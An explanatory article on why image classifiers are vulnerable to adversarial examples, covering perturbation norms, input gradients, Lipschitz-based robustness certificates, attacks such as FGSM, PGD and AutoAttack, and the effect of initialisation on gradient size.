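# Input-gradient norms, local Lipschitz constants and adversarial vulnerability

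## Adversarial examples, input gradients and Lipschitz constants

Input-gradient norms and local Lipschitz constants measure how steeply a neural network responds to changes in its input. Researchers use them to explain why an accurate image classifier will often misclassify an image after a change too small to see, a weakness called adversarial vulnerability. According to this explanation, the classifier's loss, which training minimizes, rises so steeply around ordinary images that a small step in a well-chosen direction produces a wrong answer. The idea is about as old as the study of adversarial examples in deep networks, which began in 2013, and it has since shaped defences, diagnostic plots and theorems.

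### An altered image and a budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by shifting the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The two versions look the same to a human viewer, but GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3%. These figures come from the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures.

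An adversarial example, then, is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, and it means nothing until one names a norm, the rule that turns many separate pixel changes into a single size. For a perturbation $\delta$ with coordinates $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$, the usual norms are

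$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common limit for this dataset, produces a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.031, an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of 96. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 produces a perturbation for which all three norms equal 1. A faint change spread over the whole picture is therefore small in the L-infinity norm but large in the L1 norm.

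The budget is a poor proxy for human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of an 8-bit image's range, because the image format discards them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger budget of 0.25, because nearly all of its pixels are either ink or blank and people can still read the altered digits easily.

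*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial vulnerability as the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class. Experimenters cannot try every perturbation, so they report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so any error in robust accuracy overstates the network's robustness.

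### Logits, loss and margin

A feedforward network, as Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, set it out, is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, and between layers the network applies a simple nonlinear function. The commonest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest. Softmax turns them into probabilities, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$:

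$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$. It is positive when the classifier is right, and an attacker has to reduce it to zero or below.

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 2, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. Multiplying the network's logits by ten on every input raises this margin to 20 and reduces the loss to about two billionths, but doesn't change any of the network's decisions. Loss and margin depend on a scale that doesn't affect which inputs fool the network, so it is hard to infer robustness from either.

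### Two gradients, two landscapes

The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value moves. Training uses a different gradient of the same loss: it holds the images fixed and asks how the loss changes as the weights move. Logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier, shows the difference in one line. With labels $y = \pm 1$, weights $w$ and loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$,

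$$\nabla_x L = -y\,s\,w, \qquad \nabla_w L = -y\,s\,x,$$

where $s$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. The input gradient points along the weights, and the weight gradient points along the image. Ordinary training follows the weight gradient downhill and places no direct limit on the input gradient.

For a network with many classes, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the input gradient of cross-entropy in terms of the logits. Rearranged, their formula is

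$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y).$$

The input gradient of the loss is a sum over the wrong classes, in which the slope of each class's logit relative to the correct one is weighted by that class's probability. In the example above, multiplying the logits by ten reduces the total probability of the wrong classes from 0.13 to about two billionths. The input gradient therefore nearly vanishes, even though the logits are ten times steeper.

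The phrase "smooth loss landscape" is ambiguous. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) distinguishes the input loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the input, from the weight loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the weights. The gradient explanation of adversarial examples concerns the input loss landscape. Adversarial training, which fits a network to perturbed inputs, flattens this landscape around the training images but can sharpen the weight loss landscape. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) proved for the linear case, with L2 perturbations, that larger training perturbations sharpen the weight loss landscape, and they observed the same in ResNet18, a standard image network. Sharpness in the weights is related to how well robustness carries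 over from training images to new ones.

### Lipschitz constants

A gradient describes the slope at one point, whereas a Lipschitz constant caps the slope over a whole region. In the definition that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give, a function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le K\,\|u - v\|$$

for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. The smallest $K$ that works is the Lipschitz constant. It is global if the pairs range over all inputs, and local if they must lie within a stated ball around one input. For a differentiable function with a single number as output, on a convex region such as a ball, the constant in the L2 norm equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in that region.

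A function's gradient norm at a point, its local Lipschitz constant around that point and its global Lipschitz constant can differ widely. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has slope zero at $x = 0$, a local Lipschitz constant of 2 on $[-1, 1]$, and no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole real line. Likewise, a network's gradient norm at a test image is a lower bound on the local constant around that image, which is a lower bound on the global constant.

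The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. The constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, and ReLU has constant 1. The constant of a plain ReLU network is therefore at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out. In L2 the relevant norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. This bound can be far too high. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has norm 2 and the bound is 4, but the two together never stretch any vector.

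A Lipschitz constant also depends on which function it describes, and published values are variously for the logits, the margin or the loss. In L2, neither the margin nor the cross-entropy loss can change more than $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast as the vector of logits, but the three constants do not rank networks in the same order. For example, doubling every logit doubles the constants of the logits and the margin without changing any decision, but makes the loss flatter around a confidently classified image.

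### Attacks, adversarial training and gradient masking

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Under an L-infinity budget, each pixel value can move by up to $\epsilon$ independently, so the attacker moves every one by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The L1 norm is therefore the dual of the L-infinity norm, meaning that the L1 norm of the gradient gives the steepest slope available to an L-infinity attacker. For L2 attacks, the dual norm is L2 itself.

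Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient each time. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs for each image ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

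PGD can still fail if the step size is bad or the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the need for tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. One of the PGD versions uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the class, and Square Attack queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022),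 uses it to score entries.

Adversarial training turns an attack into a defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a nested problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

in which $\theta$ stands for the weights. In practice PGD finds a damaging $\delta$ for each training image, and the weights then move to lower the loss on the altered image. Their networks kept an accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

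Other defences make attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist nearby, but the gradients are useless to an attacker because they may be too small, too noisy or point the wrong way (*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, 2018). The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses a narrower term, *obfuscated gradients*, for defences whose design makes masking inevitable. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks.

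### Where the explanation came from

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep image networks in 2013. They found the examples with a slow optimisation procedure, and noticed that an image altered to fool one network would often fool another with a different architecture or different training data. To explain the instability, they bounded how much each layer could stretch a change in its input, then multiplied these bounds to get an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Small bounds would have ruled out adversarial examples, but the bounds they found were large, which is consistent with such examples but doesn't imply that they exist.

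A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too linearly, not because they are wildly nonlinear, which had been the favoured guess. If every input to a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$ moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. This grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of magnitude 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the output moves by about 10.5. If the signs of the shifts were random, their effects would mostly cancel, and the output would typically move by about 0.03.

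Two results supported them. First, FGSM, which assumes linearity, raised one MNIST network's error to 89.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.25. Second, the direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its size. Training on FGSM examples reduced that error to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same magnitude left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested it directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a great many small regions, and the paper reports that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction tends to. It concludes that the assumption of local linearity is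 false. That is literally true, but a function made of many flat pieces may still be close to linear if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, so the number of pieces does not show how well the gradient at the image predicts the damage.

### Three claims to test

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that large input gradients make networks vulnerable, and report a one-to-one relationship between average gradient norm and vulnerability in their experiments. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) still repeats the common expectation that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants are more robust.

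If large input gradients cause adversarial vulnerability, a gradient-norm histogram should show which of two networks is more robust without anyone running an attack. The histogram plots the gradient norm at every image in a test set, and a robust network's norms should be closer to zero than a fragile one's.

The strongest claim is that small gradients indicate robustness. This does not follow from the claim that large gradients cause vulnerability, because large gradients may be only one of several causes, and because the gradient at an image may differ from the gradient a short distance away. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* warned about this in 2016, arguing that making a model robust only to very small changes is a form of gradient masking, which an attacker can bypass by building adversarial examples on a substitute model and using them against the original.

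## What the mathematics proves about gradient norms and robustness

The gradient at an image predicts how far a small attack can raise the loss. Guaranteeing that no small attack will succeed requires a limit on the slope everywhere the attacker can reach. Both results involve gradient norms and have short proofs.

### How far a small step can raise the loss

Let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the input gradient at an image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss with its tangent plane:

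$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as the budget allows. Under an L-infinity budget, the best choice is the FGSM step, $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which raises the loss by $\epsilon \|g\|_1$. Under an L2 budget, the coordinates share one allowance, and the attacker does best by pointing $\delta$ along the gradient. The loss then rises by $\epsilon \|g\|_2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rules out anything higher. Hölder's inequality extends the argument to the other norms:

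$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big[ L(x+\delta) - L(x) \big] \approx \epsilon\, \|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state this as a lemma, in which $\|g\|_q$ is the dual norm of the gradient.

Take an input with three coordinates, a gradient of $(0.3, -0.2, 0.1)$ and a budget of 0.1. The best L-infinity perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the loss by $0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06$. For an L2 attack, the gradient norm is $\sqrt{0.14} \approx 0.374$, the best perturbation is about $(0.080, -0.053, 0.027)$, and the loss rises by about 0.037.

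The L2 attack has a smaller effect here mainly because its budget is smaller. Moving three coordinates by 0.1 each gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.173, not 0.1. To compare attacks fairly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiply the L-infinity budget by $d^{1/p}$ to get the Lp budget, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With an L2 budget of 0.173, the rise is 0.065, slightly more than under L-infinity, because an L2 attacker can concentrate more of the perturbation on the steepest coordinate.

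Random noise of the same size usually has a smaller effect on the loss. Suppose each of the three coordinates randomly moves up or down by 0.1. The eight equally likely outcomes change the loss by 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0, 0, −0.02, −0.04 and −0.06. The average change is zero, and only one outcome in eight raises the loss as much as the attack does. The typical size of the change (its root mean square) is 0.037. For random signs, this size always equals $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, whereas the attack raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$.

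With three coordinates the difference is small, but it grows with dimension. If all $d$ entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the attacker's perturbation has $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect that random signs typically have, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. The advantage is smaller if a few coordinates dominate the gradient. Under an L2 budget the advantage is always $\sqrt{d}$, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still have adversarial examples very close to its test images.

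### A guarantee from the margin

The Taylor expansion is an approximation, and an attacker is free to use whatever it leaves out. A guarantee needs an inequality. Let $m(x)$ be the margin at a correctly classified image, and suppose that the margin has Lipschitz constant $K$ within a ball of radius $R$ around that image. For every perturbation inside the ball,

$$m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - K\|\delta\| ,$$

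so the margin stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $m(x)/K$. No adversarial example lies closer than

$$\min\left\{ \frac{m(x)}{K},\; R \right\}.$$

The second term is needed because $K$ bounds the slope only inside the ball. The slope may exceed $K$ outside it, so the guarantee stops at $R$ even when $m(x)/K$ is larger.

We can choose the size of the ball. A larger ball allows a larger safe radius but may also contain steeper slopes. Suppose the margin is 2 and its Lipschitz constant is 5 within radius 0.1, 6 within radius 0.3 and 10 within radius 0.5. The smallest ball guarantees a safe radius of 0.1, the middle one 0.3 and the largest only 0.2.

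Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a sharper version that treats each wrong class separately. If $c$ is the predicted class, the prediction cannot change within the radius

$$\alpha = \max_{R>0} \min\left\{ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\max_{\|y - x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla z_c(y) - \nabla z_j(y)\|_q},\; R \right\}.$$

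The proof uses the fact that an attacker must close the gap between $z_c$ and some rival logit $z_j$ to change the prediction. The change in that gap is the integral of its slope along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$. By Hölder's inequality, this integral is at most $\|\delta\|_p$ times the largest dual norm of the gap's gradient in the ball, so the perturbation must be at least as large as the gap at $x$ divided by that largest norm. Hein and Andriushchenko assumed differentiable logits, so they replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation in their networks.

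The formula uses the gradient of the difference between two logits, whose norm can be smaller than the sum of the logits' separate Lipschitz constants. If two logits both rise by 10 per unit of movement in the same direction, each has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Adding the constants gives a bound of 20 on how fast the gap between the logits can close, but the gap doesn't change. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every input, so the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

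Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used a coarser version that scales to larger networks. If $K_z$ is the L2 Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of logits, no L2 perturbation smaller than

$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K_z}$$

can change a correct prediction. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the worst case, in which the correct logit falls and one rival rises by the same amount. The vector of logits moves by at most $K_z\|\delta\|_2$, so each of the two can move by $K_z\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$, and together they close the gap by $\sqrt2\,K_z\|\delta\|_2$. Luo and colleagues give the factor for any norm as $2^{1-1/p}$. It reaches 2 for L-infinity, where both logits can move by the full amount.

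All these guarantees divide a margin by a Lipschitz constant computed for the same logits. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten, so the safe radius doesn't change.

### How much the guarantee gives away

Any valid upper bound on the constant gives a valid guarantee, but a loose bound gives a small radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues set out the losses in a chain:

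$$\frac{m(x)}{K_{\text{bound}}} \le \frac{m(x)}{K_{\text{global}}} \le \frac{m(x)}{K_{\text{local}}} \le \text{distance to the nearest adversarial example}.$$

Here $K_{\text{bound}}$ is an upper bound that Tsuzuku and colleagues computed by combining the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a small network with ordinary training, they estimated the three gaps as factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82, so nearly all of the slack came from the layer-by-layer calculation. The median certified radius was 0.012, whereas DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.97. The factors are estimates because the researchers used the largest gradients they could find in place of the true constants, and DeepFool may miss closer examples.

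Training can reduce the slack. Tsuzuku and colleagues added $\sqrt2\,c\,K_{\text{bound}}$ to every wrong class's logit during training, so that the correct class's logit had to exceed the others by enough to certify a radius of $c$. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, more than the distance at which DeepFool typically fooled the ordinary network. If $c$ is too large, the best the network can do is give the same output for every image, which makes it perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

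Using a local rather than a global constant made little difference in that experiment, but in principle the difference can be huge. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them. Those sharp changes alone would determine its global constant, which would also apply to images far from them. In their experiments, local bounds on the constant were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

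A small Lipschitz constant need not leave a network too inflexible to classify a finite training set with two classes, though this is a common objection. Petersen and Zech prove that some ReLU network classifies every training point correctly and has no adversarial example within half the distance between the closest two points with different labels. No classifier could keep its prediction fixed over a larger radius around both of those points. The theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training will find one, and it doesn't cover images outside the training set.

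### A guarantee from the loss

The same argument works with the loss in place of the margin. A cross-entropy loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ means that the correct class has a probability above one half. No other class can then match it, and the prediction must be right. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $K_L$ in a ball around the image, an attacker has to move at least

$$\frac{\log 2 - L(x)}{K_L}$$

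before the loss can reach $\log 2$, again provided that this distance stays inside the ball. With a loss of 0.1 and a constant of 2, the safe radius is $(0.693 - 0.1)/2 \approx 0.30$.

This version can fail to certify images that the margin version would certify. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and every other class about 0.09, its prediction is correct, but the loss is 1.61 and the formula gives no guarantee.

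Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, state the result for any loss with a threshold $\ell_0$ below which the classifier is always right. If the loss is the negative of the margin and the threshold is zero, their bound becomes the margin guarantee. They also conclude from the fraction that flattening the loss does not improve robustness if it also shrinks the gap $\ell_0 - L(x)$.

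Their other bound is the one that brings in the gradient at the image itself. Let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its first-order approximation after a step of size at most $\epsilon$. Then

$$L(x + \delta) \le L(x) + \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_* + \omega(\epsilon) \qquad \text{for } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon ,$$

where the star marks the dual norm. No adversarial example lies closer than $\epsilon$ if the right-hand side is at most $\ell_0$. For example, take a loss of 0.1, a gradient norm of 2, a budget of 0.2 and a threshold of $\log 2$. The gradient accounts for a rise of up to 0.4, which leaves about 0.19 for the error of the approximation. If $\omega(0.2)$ is smaller than that, the image is safe.

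Finlay and Oberman conclude that three conditions together are enough for robustness: a large gap between the loss and the threshold, a small gradient, and a small error in the first-order approximation. The third condition depends on curvature, or how the gradient changes away from the image. Neither $\omega$ nor the Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly on any but the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated both from samples, so they describe their bounds as heuristic measures in practice.

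### One gradient and the largest gradient in a ball

A guarantee requires an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant $K_L$, which is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. If that bound is small, it certifies robustness. The gradient norm at the image is only a lower bound on $K_L$, so a small value there does not certify robustness: the gradient may be larger elsewhere in the ball.

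A one-dimensional example is enough to prove this. Suppose that the margin, as the input moves a distance $t$ away from an image, is

$$m(t) = 1 - 100 \max(0,\; t - 0.01) ,$$

which a single ReLU unit can compute. At the image itself the margin is flat, so its gradient is exactly zero, and so is that of the loss. The margin starts to fall at 0.01 and reaches zero at 0.02. An attacker who looks only at the gradient learns nothing, although an adversarial example lies just beyond 0.02. The Lipschitz guarantee isn't fooled. It certifies a radius of 0.01, because any larger ball contains the steep slope.

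Finlay and Oberman also point out that, for ReLU networks in general, the loss may increase quickly after a very small step even when the local gradient is small. Tsuzuku and colleagues give this as their reason for computing upper bounds, warning that the size of the loss gradient is known to provide "a false sense of security".

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can be highly confident at a point, with an arbitrarily large margin and arbitrarily small loss, and still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant around it. In their two-class construction, one logit is always zero, and the other equals $A$ at the point and falls by $n$ per unit of movement in one direction. The margin at the point is $A$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-A})$, and the Lipschitz constant of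 the logits is $n$. Since $A$ and $n$ are independent, both can be arbitrarily large.

With $A = 20$ and $n = 1000$ in this construction, the loss at the starting point is about two billionths and its gradient has norm about two millionths. For an L2 budget of 0.03, the first-order formula predicts a rise in loss of about 0.00000006, but the loss actually reaches 10 because the decision boundary is only 0.02 away. The margin guarantee gives a radius of exactly 0.02 here, since the logits are linear, and the loss guarantee gives about 0.017 with the best choice of ball. The gradient of the logits would have revealed the vulnerability, because it has norm 1000 everywhere. The loss gradient is small because the softmax flattens the loss wherever the network is very confident. In the ReLU example, by contrast, the logits themselves are flat at the image, so no gradient taken there would reveal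 the problem.

Asante and colleagues looked for a better way to choose which training images to perturb in adversarial training. They compared each image with an altered copy that keeps the same label, and scored it by dividing the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. This score can't exceed the network's Lipschitz constant on any ball that contains both images. As with gradient norms, a high score proves that the network is steep somewhere nearby, and a low score doesn't rule that out. However, the alterations include flips and crops, which usually move an image much further than an attacker's budget allows, so the steep region may be outside the attacker's reach.

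The score was still useful in practice. On CIFAR-10, when Asante and colleagues perturbed only the 20% of images with the highest scores in each training batch, robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack was 38.5%. Choosing the images by margin gave 31.9%, no better than choosing them at random (32.0%). This suggests the margin at a single point is a poor predictor of which images need the extra training, though a stronger attack might narrow the differences.

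### When a large gradient leads to a wrong label

A large gradient proves that, for a small enough budget, an attacker can raise the loss quickly, but the loss can rise without changing the predicted label. For an image with a loss of 0.1, a gradient with an L1 norm of 5, and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the predicted rise is 0.25, which takes the loss to 0.35. The correct class still has a probability of about 0.70, so the classifier is still right. If the loss had started at 0.6, the same rise would have reduced that probability to about 0.43, and a two-class network would have misclassified the image.

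Simon-Gabriel and colleagues distinguish *adversarial damage*, the average increase in loss under attack, from *adversarial vulnerability*, which concerns changes of label. Their lemma is about damage. If damage is measured in errors instead of cross-entropy, it equals the drop in accuracy. This can be smaller than vulnerability, which also counts changes from one wrong class to another. Damage measured this way equals vulnerability if the classifier made no errors before the attack.

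Petersen and Zech give conditions under which a steep slope does produce an adversarial example. They consider a two-class ReLU network that predicts the sign of a single output $\Phi(x)$. Within one linear piece of the network, the distance to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|\Phi(x)|}{\|\nabla \Phi(x)\|_2} .$$

Where the network is linear around an input, the distance to the decision boundary is the size of the output (the margin) divided by the gradient norm. With a gradient norm of 20, an output of 2 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.1, while an output of 40 puts it at 2. A step slightly longer than this distance, straight towards the boundary, changes the prediction. It produces an adversarial example if the linear piece extends further than the step in every direction and the true label stays the same over that distance. The condition on the linear piece is demanding, since the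 straight path from an image to its FGSM version typically crosses many pieces. When that condition fails, the theorem doesn't apply, and the network may or may not be vulnerable.

A steep slope can even be harmless at every perturbation budget. Suppose the margin at distance $t$ from an image is $1 + 0.01 \sin(1000t)$. Its slope at the image is 10, but the margin never falls below 0.99, so no attack can succeed. The Lipschitz guarantee certifies a radius of only 0.1, because it must allow for the margin continuing to fall at its steepest rate. A gradient that is large relative to the margin therefore always limits the radius that a Lipschitz argument can certify, whether or not an adversarial example exists.

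Other certificates don't use slopes. Petersen and Zech describe an algorithm that carries upper and lower limits on each unit's value through the network, and these limits hold for all inputs within the budget. This takes roughly as much computation as classifying one image. If both limits on the output have the same sign, no attack within the budget can change the prediction, however steep the function is in that region.

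## Why neural networks have large input gradients

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the large input gradients of neural networks to the random weights with which training begins, and predict that the gradient's size grows with the number of pixels. Ordinary training doesn't directly limit the gradient, but that alone doesn't explain why it is large.

### One neuron with many inputs

A single neuron multiplies each of $d$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Standard initialisation draws the weights at random with variance $1/d$, so a typical weight has magnitude $1/\sqrt d$. With this scaling, if the pixel values have a mean square of 1, the output does too, whatever $d$ is. Weights of magnitude $1/d$ would shrink the output to about $1/\sqrt d$, and in a deep network the signal would shrink to almost nothing within a few layers.

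The neuron's input gradient is simply its list of weights. The L2 norm of that list is about 1 for any $d$, but the L1 norm grows:

$$\|w\|_1 \approx d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt d .$$

An L-infinity attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can therefore change the output by about $\epsilon\sqrt d$, while the unperturbed output stays near 1. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that this change would grow in proportion to $d$, because they held the size of the weights fixed. With weights of magnitude $1/\sqrt d \approx 0.0026$ instead of 0.01, the change calculated earlier for a 224-by-224 colour image falls from 10.5 to 2.7.

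The other attack norms lead to the same growth. If every entry of the gradient has magnitude $1/\sqrt d$, its Lq norm is $d^{1/q - 1/2}$. The comparable Lp budget is $\epsilon\, d^{1/p}$. Since $1/p + 1/q = 1$, the product of the norm and the budget is again $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

### From one neuron to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds for deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, under these assumptions:

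- Each weight has mean zero and variance $2/k$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to its neuron. This is He initialisation, a common default for ReLU networks.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and any two weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- The neurons form layers, and each ReLU outputs zero half of the time, independently of the weights.
- Every pixel reaches the output through the same mix of paths.

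The first two assumptions hold by design before training, and the third is usually a good approximation. The symmetry assumption is exact for fully connected networks and nearly exact for convolutional ones, because they treat pixels at the image edge slightly differently. Even without the symmetry assumption, the L2 norm of each logit's gradient doesn't depend on $d$.

The proof counts the paths from a given pixel to a given logit, of which there are $n_1 n_2$ in a network with hidden layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons. The derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel is the sum, over the active paths, of the product of each path's weights. Squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights removes the cross terms. Each step along a path contributes a weight variance of $2/k$ and a one-half chance that the ReLU is on, which multiply to $1/k$. Each path therefore contributes $1/(d\,n_1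 n_2)$, and the $n_1 n_2$ paths together contribute $1/d$. The hidden-layer widths cancel, as they would at any depth, so the derivative has magnitude $1/\sqrt d$ whatever the architecture.

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of these logit gradients, with weights that depend on the predicted probabilities. For an untrained ten-class network that gives every class a probability of 0.1, each entry of the loss gradient has magnitude $0.95/\sqrt d$.

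A 224-by-224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. The theory therefore predicts that the L1 gradient norm and the first-order rise in loss for the same L-infinity budget will both be seven times as large.

The theorem does not cover average pooling, which replaces a block of $a$ neurons with their mean, because the pooling weights are fixed at $1/a$ rather than random with size about $1/\sqrt a$. Each average-pooling layer should shrink the logit gradients by a factor of $\sqrt a$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with average pooling and 20 with each of two other ways of shrinking the image. All three designs had similar accuracy, and the average-pooling networks were the least vulnerable. However, the benefit was smaller than predicted because training raised these networks' gradients to about ten times their initial size. The theory also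 does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections break its assumptions.

### Enlarged images

Weights stop being independent once training begins, so the prediction must be tested on trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD adversarial training strength. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and they spread out the filters on larger images so that each filter covered a similar part of the image.

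After ordinary training, the average L1 gradient norm on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same at every size. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it. Accuracy barely changed until the training was about strong enough to remove the growth, and then began to fall. PGD-trained networks with the same accuracy were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

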